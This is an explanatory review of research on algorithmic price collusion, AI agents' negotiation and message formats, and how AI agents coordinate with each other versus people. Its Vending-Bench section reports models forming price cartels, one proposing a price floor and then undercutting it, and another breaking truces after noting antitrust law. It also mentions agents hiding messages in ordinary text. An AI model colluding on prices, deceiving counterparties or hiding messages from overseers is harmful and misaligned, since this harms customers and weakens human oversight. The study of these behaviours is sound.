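Many firms already let software set their prices. Some of their rivals do the same and others leave pricing to managers, so a market can include competition between two algorithms, between an algorithm and a human, and between two humans. Competing sellers would all earn more if nobody undercut. An open agreement to fix prices is usually illegal, but sellers can sometimes get the same result by watching and responding to each other's prices, which economists call tacit collusion. It benefits the firms that use the algorithms, at their customers' expense.

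### How two sellers can keep a price high

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, used a market simple enough to work out by hand. In every round, 60 customers each buy one unit from the cheapest firm if the price is at most 4. The firms have no costs and choose whole-number prices. If they charge the same price, they share the customers equally.

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
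|---|---|---|
| Both charge 4 | 120 | 120 |
| First firm charges 3, second charges 4 | 180 | 0 |
| Both charge 1 | 30 | 30 |

The firms earn the most in total at a price of 4. Werner treats 1 as the competitive price because a firm could undercut it only by charging nothing.

A firm that cuts its price from 4 to 3 gains 60 in that round. But its rival has a 95% chance of getting another round in which to respond. Suppose both firms then charge 1 for one round before returning to 4. The firm that undercut earns 30 in that round instead of 120, so its expected loss is 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, more than the 60 it gained. If both firms expect this punishment, neither has a reason to undercut, and the price stays at 4 without any communication.

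A third firm makes this harder. Each firm then earns only 80 at a price of 4, so a firm that undercuts the others gains 100. One round of punishment costs that firm 0.95 × (80 – 20) = 57, which is no longer enough to deter undercutting.

### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations have to disclose their prices, so rivals and researchers can follow every change. Pricing software that learns from data became widely available to the stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how the software affected stations' margins, the gap between the retail price and the wholesale cost.

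Since there was no record of which stations used the software, the researchers had to infer it from how prices behaved. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a shorter article with the same main title:

1. For each station, they measured how often the price changed each day, how fast it responded to rivals' prices, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and local weather.
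2. For each of these four measures, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply.
3. They classed the station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two measures came within four weeks of each other.

About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes happened in the summer of 2017, which fits the arrival of the software.

Margins at stations that adopted the software might have risen anyway. For example, a station might buy the software when a new housing estate brings it more customers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's headquarters may subsidise the software for reasons unrelated to any one station's circumstances. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but the effect depended on the station's rivals.

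| Market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| A station without local rivals adopts | No increase |
| Some, but not all, of two or three rival stations adopt | No increase |
| All of two or three rival stations adopt | Almost 40% higher than where none adopted |

A margin of 10 cents a litre would therefore rise to almost 14 cents if two rivals both used the software, but would stay at 10 cents if only one did. Better forecasts of demand can't easily explain this rise, because they should also have helped stations without rivals. Where every station in a market had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishment in the two-firm example, although stations that compete hard also match each other's cuts.

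The main doubt about the study is whether it isolated the effect of the software. A new pricing policy alone could change how often a station adjusts its prices and how fast it responds to rivals, so the test might count that station as an adopter. Using the brand's adoption rate does not fully solve this problem, because if headquarters introduced the software and a policy of higher margins together, the estimate would include the effects of both. Stations without the new software may also have used simpler programs, so the study does not cleanly compare human pricing with algorithmic pricing.

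Another possible explanation for the rise in margins is that rival stations bought their pricing software from the same supplier. Clark and Ershov point out that a supplier could collect data from all its customers and coordinate their prices, as a cartel organiser would. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) describes how, even without such coordination, firms with similar algorithms may find each other easier to predict. In the United States, more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 accused RealPage, which makes pricing software for landlords, of helping them coordinate rents. Clark and Ershov could not observe which software the German stations used. If a common supplier caused the rise in margins, the rise would not show that independent AI systems coordinate easily.

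Automatic pricing might also raise prices without the software learning to punish rivals for undercutting. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* models a firm whose faster software lets it commit to matching its rivals' prices. The rivals then have less reason to undercut, so prices can rise even if only one firm has the faster software. The German stations showed no such rise when only some of them adopted pricing software. But the model also predicts high prices when every firm uses fast software, which fits the German results.

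### Algorithms that learn by trial and error

Simulations can rule out a common supplier by having each firm's algorithm learn separately. In the paper that started much of this research, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated firms that set prices by Q-learning, a standard method of learning from trial and error. The algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish undercutting for several rounds, although they had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate.

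Werner ran similar simulations in the market described above. Each algorithm keeps a table with a row for every combination of prices that the firms could have charged in the last round, and a column for every price it could charge next. Two firms with six possible prices need 36 rows and 216 entries. Each entry is an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. In every round, the algorithm

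1. finds the row for the last round's prices,
2. usually chooses the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes chooses one at random,
3. moves the estimate for that price slightly towards the profit it just made plus 0.95 times the highest estimate in the next row.

The random choices become rarer as learning goes on. In Werner's main settings for two firms, each update moves an estimate only about 2.7% of the way toward the value implied by the latest round. If the estimate is 1,000 and that value is 1,320, the estimate rises to about 1,009.

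Pairs of these algorithms reached an average price of 3.97, almost the highest that customers would pay. In 81% of the two-firm simulations, the algorithms learned to respond to undercutting in a way that made it unprofitable.

Critics object that this learning is too slow for real markets. Werner considered an algorithm finished learning only when its preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. At one price change an hour, those rounds alone would take more than 11 years. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulation before using it, as Werner did, but only if it knew enough about its market to simulate it.

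The results also depend on the settings, especially with three firms. Werner tried 10,000 combinations of how fast the algorithms learned and how fast they reduced their random choices. Across these combinations, 53% of algorithms in three-firm markets learned always to charge the competitive price, compared with almost none in two-firm markets. With Werner's main settings, the share in three-firm markets was only 1%. Werner chose the main settings by looking for algorithms that were profitable and hard to exploit, as a firm presumably would. The results therefore describe algorithms that firms might want to use, and an algorithm with badly chosen settings could be much less collusive.

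### Markets with human and algorithmic sellers

Werner also recruited 313 people. Most of them set prices in the same market, against each other or against algorithms that had finished learning. Participants knew which firms used an algorithm. Each algorithm's earnings went to a participant who made no decisions, so people could not assume that undercutting it was harmless.

| Sellers | Average price with two firms | Average price with three firms |
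|---|---|---|
| All human | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One algorithm, the rest human | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two algorithms and one human | – | 2.48 |
| All algorithms | 3.97 | 2.26 |

With two firms, replacing one person with an algorithm made no clear difference to the price (2.61, against 2.48 between two people), but replacing both raised it by 1.49, to 3.97. With prices in place of agreement rates, AA + HH – 2 × HA is 3.97 + 2.48 – 2 × 2.61 = 1.23. The advantage therefore appeared only between two algorithms, as it did at the German petrol stations and in the experiment by Crandall and colleagues when players could not exchange messages.

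Human mistakes explain part of the gap. The algorithm charged 4 if both firms had charged 4 or both had charged 1 in the last round, and it charged 1 in every other situation its strategy could produce. A person who always charged 4 would earn 120 per round. A person who charged 3 every time the algorithm returned to 4 would alternate between earning 180 and 30, averaging 105. By the last of three games, an estimated 61% of people were cooperating with the algorithm, 29% were exploiting it in this way and 10% were always charging 1, so about four in ten were reducing their own profit as well as the algorithm's.

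The algorithms also had much more practice. They had trained together until their prices settled, while people played 53 rounds in all. The average price between two people rose from 2.14 in the first game to 2.84 in the third, still far below the algorithms' 3.97. But in three-firm markets, people caught up. Their average price in the third game was 2.40, and the difference from the algorithms' 2.26 could easily be due to chance.

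Algorithms that train together might learn habits that work only with each other, but real rivals' algorithms would usually have trained separately. This seems not to matter much with two firms, because the 100 best algorithms all learned the same rule and would have cooperated with each other from the start. With three firms, 53% of the best algorithms learned longer punishments, most of which were unique to the group they had trained in.

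The mixed markets with three firms also show why adding an algorithm can lower prices. Prices averaged only 1.32 with one algorithm and two people, because both people had to charge 4 in the same round to keep the algorithm cooperating, and they usually failed. A person who faced two algorithms did not have to coordinate with another person, but could gain by exploiting the algorithms. Alternating between payoffs of 180 and 20 yields 100 on average, compared with 80 for always charging 4.

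A more forgiving algorithm had a better effect on cooperation. In *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, Normann and Sternberg (2021) ran three-firm markets in which sellers could choose only a high price or a low one. In some markets, an algorithm replaced one of the three people. It charged the high price in the first round. After that, its probability of charging the high price equaled the share of its rivals that had done so in the previous round. If one of the two rivals undercut, this algorithm still charged the high price half the time, while Werner's would normally have dropped to the competitive price.

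The researchers told some participants whether an algorithm was present and told others only that there was a 50% chance of one. The table shows how often sellers, including the algorithm, charged the high price in the middle rounds of the last game.

| What participants knew | Three people | Two people and an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an algorithm was present | 28% | 38% |
| Only that there was a 50% chance of one | 22% | 51% |

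Over all three games, the algorithm clearly increased cooperation only among people who did not know whether it was present. But Normann and Sternberg found no clear effect of telling people whether it was present, so the algorithm's behaviour seems to have mattered more than people's beliefs. When participants had to guess, those in all-human markets put the chance that they had faced an algorithm at 58% on average, while those who had faced one put it at 46%. Participants may have taken cooperation as a sign that the others were human.

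Three copies of Normann and Sternberg's algorithm would always charge the high price, because each starts with it and keeps charging it as long as the others do, although they did not run such a market. In markets that mixed the algorithm with humans, firms had little reason to adopt it, because its owner earned less than the human rivals, who could undercut it.

Whether two algorithms set prices against each other also depends on the people who own them. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants could use an algorithm that colludes more than people do when it plays itself. Some could hand pricing over to it, while others could override its recommendations. Participants delegated between 45% and 86% of the time, and more often when they could override the algorithm. Yet prices in both conditions were lower than when two people set them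 without an algorithm. Firms that keep managers involved may therefore never get the high prices that two algorithms can reach alone.

### Language models that set prices

The objection about slow learning does not apply to language models, because they don't need a separate training period for each market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) note in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. Their experiments put language models in the kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had studied.

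Each model set one firm's price and had instructions to maximise long-term profit. After every round, it received all the prices and the quantity its own firm had sold. It was not told how demand depended on price or that its rival was a machine, and it could not send messages. Two such models quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level. The same happened when different kinds of algorithmic agents competed in one market, and with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

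These results also depend on settings, which for language models include the wording of the instructions. Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions that differed by only a few lines. One repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first brought profits close to the most that a single owner of both firms could have earned. A manager could tell a model to focus on long-term profit without intending collusion.

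Models with the first version also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected their prices, the researchers returned to an earlier point in a simulation and replaced the model's written reasoning with a passage from another run about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices, so this reasoning was at least part of the cause.

This explanation does not require the models to recognise each other or be especially compatible, and skilled people may reason in much the same way. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Han, Huffman and Liu in which human managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills more often undercut rivals and got into price wars. A language model might therefore sustain high prices with a skilled manager as well as with another model. Fish and colleagues did not test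 this, because no people set prices in their experiments.

Language models may find other ways to avoid competing. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which simulated firms run by language models sold several products. The firms divided the market by specialising in different products, again without sending each other messages.

### Price-fixing by vending agents

When agents can write to each other, they can fix prices openly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which models manage competing vending machines at the same location. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with a rival on the price of bottled water, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

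Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than earlier models. When Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

In July 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 compete in a vending simulation that covered one year. The agents emailed each other under pseudonyms, as Vending Times reports in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The technology news site TechFeed reports that they knew their rivals were AIs but not which models.

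All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). If 300 customers had divided equally between the three machines at $2.15, each machine would have made a profit of 100 × $0.65 = $65. If the one-cent cut had attracted all 300 customers to Sol's machine, Sol would have made 300 × $0.64 = $192.

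Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point Opus 5 noted that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but it later proposed similar arrangements.

These agents reached agreements easily but often broke them. The two language models in the experiments by Fish and colleagues kept prices high without making any promises. One possible reason for the difference is that a seller with two rivals has more to gain by undercutting than a seller with one. The vending tests had few runs, and the agents were instructed to make money, so the results are weak evidence of how often agents would form or break cartels in real markets. No people ran competing machines, so it is unknown whether a human seller would have accepted the $2.15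 minimum as readily or kept to it longer.

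## What shared message formats change

The agents that fixed the price of drinks in Andon Labs' simulation wrote to each other by email, so a person could have read their messages and joined in. AI agents can also exchange offers in formats that suit software better than people. If such formats make agreement easier, two AIs would have an advantage over an AI and a person.

### How agents exchange offers

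Suppose an agent wants to offer the used bicycle for $52. In ordinary language, it might write:

> You can have the bike for $52 if you collect it by Friday.

It could also send a structured message, in which each piece of information has a labelled place:

```json
{
  "type": "offer",
  "item": "used bicycle",
  "price": 52.00,
  "currency": "USD",
  "collect_by": "2026-10-16",
  "offer_expires": "2026-10-14"
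}
```

This message is in JSON, a text format that programs often use to exchange data. It specifies which Friday the seller means and how long the offer stands, which the sentence does not. A schema lists the fields a message must contain, so software can reject an offer that has no price. *LLM-X* (2026), a system through which people's personal agents negotiate, has schemas for requesting, making, accepting and rejecting offers.

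Software can translate between structured messages and ordinary sentences. In the price negotiations run by Zhang and colleagues, the simulated counterpart chose an action and a price. A language model then put them into a sentence, under instructions to repeat the price exactly and add no new information. A person could also bargain through structured messages by filling in a form.

Schemas don't prevent every misunderstanding. Liang and Xu found four contracts in which GPT-4o-mini gave the price per unit where the total payment belonged. If 80 units cost $45 each, the total is $3,600, but a format check would also accept 45 because it is a valid number.

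Agent protocols are broader rules for how agents find each other, exchange messages and keep track of work. Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, has four main parts, according to the Agentic AI Foundation:

- an Agent Card, which describes an agent's abilities and how to contact it,
- a Task, which records the work and its progress,
- a Message, which can contain text, structured data, raw bytes or a web address,
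- an Artifact, which is the result of the task.

Two agents could use Agent2Agent to haggle in English or exchange JSON offers. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without sharing their internal thoughts or plans. This suits bargaining because a seller's agent can make offers without revealing that it would accept as little as $40.

Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects an agent to tools and data, such as a shop's stock list. Payment protocols, such as Google's Agent Payments Protocol, let an agent present a digitally signed record of what its user has authorised it to buy. None of these protocols specifies how much an agent should ask for or when it should concede.

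Agents can also skip language and send each other numbers from inside the model.

| Format | What an agent sends | Who can read it | Could a person take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | Sentences | Anyone who knows the language | Yes |
| Fixed schema | Labelled fields | Software, and people with a little practice | Yes, through a form |
| Agent protocol | Text, data or files, with details of the task | Software, and people who open the contents | Yes, through an app |
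| Internal states | Long lists of numbers | A compatible model | Not directly |

### Bargaining with numbers alone

People find it harder to agree when they can exchange only numbers. Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues (2023), in *Language of Bargaining*, had people negotiate the sale of a house once by voice call and once by typing numbers, with a different partner each time. The seller's limit was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000.

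| | Voice call | Typed numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 97.2% | 90.0% |
| Average length | 6.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Average number of new offers | 6.1 | 17.9 |
| Average price | $229,800 | $229,900 |
| Standard deviation of prices | $3,100 | $10,400 |

The average price was almost the same with and without speech, but prices varied much more without it. If every price had been between the two limits, the standard deviation could have been at most about $5,000. Without speech it was higher, so some people who exchanged only numbers must have agreed to a price beyond their own limit.

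*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared these results with those of four small OpenAI models. Each model negotiated the same sale with a copy of itself, using either written messages or numbers alone.

| Negotiators | Median price with words | Median price with numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 |
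| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |

People settled in the middle whether or not they could use words, while two of the models sold at the seller's limit, which left the seller with no gain. With or without words, the models acting as buyers started from $225,000, the lowest price a seller could accept. Human buyers' offers centred on about $230,000. Shah and colleagues define the starting point in one place as the opening offer and in another as the centre of a curve fitted to all of a player's offers.

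The models may not have worked out the seller's limit themselves. Some sellers revealed it early, against their instructions. The buyer instructions Shah and colleagues published for a later part of the study also set a target of $225,000. If the instructions for the main comparison did the same, the buyers may just have been following them.

Shah and colleagues do not report how often the models agreed, so their study can't show whether words helped the models reach a deal. Liang and Xu tested this by rerunning their main set of supply-contract negotiations without messages. The agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, the share of the surplus captured fell from 95.4% to 92.8%, and the average length rose from 2.98 rounds to 3.15. The share captured fell only from 98.9% to 98.3% for the strongest models, but from 91.0% to 87.7% for the weakest.

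When bargainers could not use words, the agreement rate fell by about 7 percentage points for people and 2.5 for models. AI agents may therefore depend less on conversation than people do, and a switch to numerical offers could widen the gap between AI pairs and human pairs. But the two experiments used different games, and the people lost live speech while the models lost only written messages.

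Removing words also changed who gained. GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while results for Google's two stronger models shifted towards sellers. A firm that chooses a format to save money may also get worse terms.

### Facebook's negotiators

Researchers at Facebook trained agents to negotiate in English (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). *Deal or No Deal?* describes something much less dramatic than the popular account, in which the agents invented a secret language and Facebook shut them down in alarm.

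Two players had to divide a few books, hats and balls, which each valued differently. They exchanged messages and then separately reported what they had agreed. If their reports differed or they made no deal, both got nothing. The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. They then had it practise against a copy of itself and rewarded it for the points it won.

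That reward did not require good English. When both copies learned at once, they drifted away from human language, since each only had to be understood by the other. The project was meant to produce agents that could talk to people, so the researchers let only one copy learn, kept the other fixed, and mixed in further training on human conversations. Lewis and colleagues do not mention shutting anything down or report that the drifting agents reached better deals.

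The paper's other results give more detail on which bargainers reach agreement with each other. The "hard bargainer" in the table is the version that practised bargaining to score points and planned ahead by simulating how a conversation might continue.

| Pairing | Negotiations that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 80.1% |
| Imitating model and person | 76.5% |
| Two imitating models | 87.9% |
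| Hard bargainer and person | 57.2% |
| Hard bargainer and imitating model | 94.4% |

For the imitating model, AA + HH – 2 × HA is 87.9 + 80.1 – 2 × 76.5 = 15 points, so two models agreed more often than we would expect from the other pairings. Prejudice against machines can't easily explain this, because the researchers told people that their partners were human and few seemed to notice that they weren't. The comparison is imperfect because the figure for two people comes from the conversations collected for training, not the later test.

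All of these pairings used English, so the message format can't explain the differences between them. The hard bargainer often repeated the same demand in new words. The imitating model tended to give in to it, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. With failed negotiations counted as zero, the hard bargainer averaged 4.6 points out of 10 against people, about the same as the imitating model's 4.7. The hard bargainer's human partners averaged 4.2 points, compared with 5.8 for the imitating model's.

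### Gibberlink

In February 2025, the software engineers Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko demonstrated Gibberlink at a hackathon in London. In their video, one AI agent calls another to ask about booking a hotel for a wedding. After discovering that they are both AIs, they switch from speech to beeps.

The engineers had instructed the agents to switch to beeps, which came from ggwave, an existing program that encodes text as sound. A person listening to the call could not understand the beeps, but anyone with ggwave could decode them.

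Gibberlink shows that two machines can save time by not generating and recognising speech. It doesn't show that they bargain better, because the agents were only exchanging booking details. If both agents are online, they could also skip the phone call and send the text directly.

### Exchanging internal states

A language model calculates with long lists of numbers and turns the results into words only at the end. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 methods for passing these numbers directly from one model to another. Many of these methods transfer the key-value cache, a working memory that the model builds as it reads. The receiving model can then continue as if it had read the text itself.

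This saves the sender from writing a message and the receiver from reading it. It might also preserve more information. Liu calculates that one token (a word or part of a word) conveys at most about 15 to 17 bits, while the model's internal state at that moment can hold more than 40,000. But a message contains many tokens, and much of the internal state may be useless to the receiver.

Some early measurements are favourable. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) report that their method was 8.5 times as fast as text and gave more accurate answers. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reports better results than text in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and model pairs, using only models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

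Better answers don't prove that the receiver used what the sender knew. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested whether it did by swapping the caches. In one test, the sender read four made-up facts, each linking a nonsense name to a nonsense word, and the receiver had to say which of the four names went with a given word. The main model tested answered every question correctly with the right cache, but only 23–25% with a cache from irrelevant facts, which is about what guessing would give.

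The results were very different on standard test questions, which the receiver could attempt alone. In the Qwen3 models, replacing the right cache with one from another question changed accuracy by less than 2.8 percentage points. On medical questions, blanking out the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but using the wrong question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. Receiving some cache evidently helped, but it hardly mattered whether it came from the same question. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) likewise warns that final accuracy alone can't show that a receiver used the message.

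Models also have to be compatible. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, successfully shared caches between copies of a small model, as long as the receiver kept its own cache and used the sender's alongside it. Sharing internal states between models from different families did not help the receiver. They also cite a controlled study by Wenzel in which sharing internal states worked as well as sharing text but never better.

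These limits matter for bargaining because a buyer and a seller often use models from different companies. Exchanging internal states also requires access to the inside of both models, which companies that sell the use of their models generally do not provide. Liu recommends the method mainly for agents that work closely together and have a similar design, and ordinary language for communication between organisations.

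In all of these tests, the models were working towards the same correct answer, so the results show how well one model can inform another, but not what would happen if their interests conflicted. A bargaining agent would have good reason to refuse to share its cache. If the seller's agent has read that its limit is $40, its cache may reveal that limit to the buyer, as the caches in Cheng and colleagues' test revealed private facts.

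A buyer's agent would also have little reason to trust a cache it received. When Cheng and colleagues supplied a cache containing the wrong facts, the receiver gave the answer those facts implied about 64% of the time. A dishonest seller could perhaps have its model read a false limit of $55 and send the resulting cache. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark that would reveal whether somebody had altered a cache in transit, but the false cache would pass because nobody had altered it after it was sent.

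### What a format cannot fix

A good format can make offers clearer, cheaper and faster to exchange. It can also improve the order in which agents make decisions. *LLM-X* has a setting that makes an agent collect every offer before choosing. This would stop a seller from winning just by making the first offer, which could happen in the simulated market built mainly at Microsoft.

Faster messages do not necessarily lead to agreement in fewer rounds. When Liang and Xu removed the penalty for delay from the game and the instructions, the average negotiation grew from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, with no clear change in the surplus captured. Two agents that exchange offers in seconds could still finish long before two people, although waiting for a person to approve the deal may use up most of the time saved. Faster communication is also part of the argument that AI systems would ally against humans,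 but it does not give the parties a reason to agree.

A seller can enter a false limit in a "minimum price" field as easily as she can say it aloud, so no format can make her tell the truth. Agents might also hide messages inside ordinary text, so readable messages don't guarantee openness.

A clear agreement can also fail because one side gains by breaking it. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a clear minimum price for drinks and then undercut it. A more precise message would not have changed the expected profit from breaking the agreement.

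Digital signatures can solve part of this problem by proving who made an offer and whether their principal authorised it. The proof is useful only if a court or a payment system acts on it. For example, a payment service could hold the buyer's $52 until the bicycle arrives, so the seller would gain nothing by keeping the bicycle. This arrangement would work as well for a human buyer as for an AI agent.

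## Whether similar training makes AI systems better partners for each other

Two agents that exchange clear offers may still expect different things of each other. The bicycle can sell at any price between $40 and $60, and bargainers who both expect an even split will settle sooner than bargainers who don't. Such a shared expectation is a convention. Agents that learned from the same data, or practised with each other, may share conventions that a person doesn't know.

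### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains the problem with a game for two players who can't communicate. Each player pulls one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they earn its reward, and otherwise they earn nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. The players have no shared labels for telling the nine apart.

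Suppose two agents each pull one of ten levers and earn points only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two agents that train together can settle on any of the nine and earn 1 point every time, but a pair trained separately will probably settle on a different one. When an agent from one pair meets an agent from the other, their levers match about one time in nine, so they earn 0.11 points on average. Two agents that haven't trained together can earn 0.9 points if they both notice that the 0.9 lever is the only one that stands out, and so both pull it.

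Pulling the 0.9 lever is a good choice only if the other player reasons the same way. A partner who picks at random among the other nine levers will never match it. But if every designer builds agents that follow this reasoning, none of them gains by building a different kind.

Ordinary self-play never leads to the 0.9 lever, because two agents that can agree on a lever during practice always score higher with one worth 1 point. Other-Play shuffles the levers separately for each player during practice, so one player's fourth lever may be the other's seventh. The agents then can't coordinate by always pulling the fourth lever, and only the 0.9 lever still lets them match reliably. In the experiment, the self-play agents scored 1 point with their training partners but failed with unfamiliar ones, while the Other-Play agents scored 0.9 with both.

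People often solve such problems with knowledge from outside the game. In a puzzle by the economist Thomas Schelling, two friends who have lost each other in New York have to guess where to meet, and a famous landmark is a better guess than a random street corner. An agent trained on human writing could make the same guess, but one that has only practised with a copy of itself could not.

### Cooking with a stranger

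Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested whether self-play produces habits that people can't follow. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points.

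Some agents learned by self-play, some by practising with a varied group of agents, and some by practising with a program that imitated people. The researchers had recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games in each kitchen. They built the practice program from some of these recordings and used the rest to build a second imitation of human play for testing. The self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves but much worse when paired with the test program.

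Sixty people then each played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agents that had practised with the imitation human scored higher than both other kinds in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of those kinds in the other two. In some cases, they and their human partners scored higher than two people playing together.

The self-play agents failed because of particular habits. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited for their partner to deliver soup from it, while the person was filling the bottom pot. In another, they relied on everyone walking around the counter in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until they gave way. Many players learned to work around these habits, which may be why the self-play agents did less badly with people than with the imitation.

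Self-play had already produced agents that beat experts at chess and Go. Carroll and colleagues explain that the other player's mistakes help an agent in a competitive game but hurt it in a cooperative one. In their example, an agent expects its partner to make the best choice and aims for a reward of 8, but gets 1 when the partner chooses differently. Bargaining is partly competitive and partly cooperative. A seller's agent gains if the buyer forgets to haggle, but it may lose the sale if it misjudges what the buyer will accept.

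Later agents have done better with people, although a varied set of practice partners isn't always enough. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had practised with many partners but ignored a person who was trying to cook tomato soup and added onions, which made the soup worthless. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in one of the kitchens. Only CoMeDi, whose training exposed it to deliberately different conventions, beat the average score of 3.25 that people had achieved with an expert human partner, and the difference was barely statistically significant.

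### Hints in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, two players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in the right order. Each player can see the other's cards but not their own. They communicate mainly through hints, each of which identifies all of the partner's cards of one colour or one number. A perfect score is 25, and the game ends early if the players make three mistakes.

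Because hints are scarce, good players give them extra meanings. Two agents might learn that a hint of "blue" means "play the first card from the left", whatever colour that card is. Hu and colleagues found that one agent hinted a certain colour to make its partner discard its first card, while another agent took the same hint to mean that it should play its second card.

Researchers used each of four methods to train 12 agents with slightly different network designs, then had agents trained by the same method play with each other.

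| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| Self-play and practice at judging which cards are playable | 24.1 | 17.7 |
| All three | 24.1 | 22.1 |

Agents trained by each of the four methods scored about 24 with their training partners, so that score is almost no help in predicting how well an agent will do with others. Even agents trained by the same method could do terribly together if they had trained separately.

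Twenty members of a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They made three mistakes in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and in 85% of games with the self-play agent.

The self-play agent scored lower with partners less similar to it: 23.99 with itself, 20.99 with agents that differed only in the random numbers used during training, and 9.15 with people. Hu and colleagues did not have pairs of people play each other for comparison, so people's weaker play may explain part of the drop. But the same people scored 6.6 points more with the Other-Play agent on the same sets of decks, so much of the difficulty came from how the self-play agent played.

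Other-Play doesn't remove every convention. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), its agents tend to hint a card's number to signal that their partner can play it. A partner who uses colour hints for this purpose would have to learn the agents' convention.

In both Overcooked and Hanabi, the players share a single score, so they never have to divide a surplus. The results show that joint practice can make agents understand each other better than they understand people, but not that such agents would give up anything for each other.

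### Whether language models favour their own kind

In several studies cited in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), language models cooperated much more than people in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed. A Qwen model always cooperated in both conditions, and a Gemma model's cooperation rate fell only from 93% to 88%. A player who expects to meet the same partner again has more reason to cooperate, so these models, which responded little or not at all to the change, apparently cooperated by default.

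*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time on average in similar one-round games. The company that made a model explained more of the variation than the model's size, generation or ability to reason at length, which suggests that each company's training has a distinct effect on cooperation.

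Two models can be very similar and still be bad partners. If two copies of GPT-5 Nano each cooperated 1.5% of the time, independently of each other, both would defect in 97% of games. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 would both cooperate in about 51%. A Nano and an Opus would both cooperate in only 1%, but because Nano almost never cooperates rather than because the models differ. The rates also depend on how researchers set up the game. Tewolde and colleagues found that all the newer models they tested, including Anthropic's, almost always defected when they had no way to make commitments.

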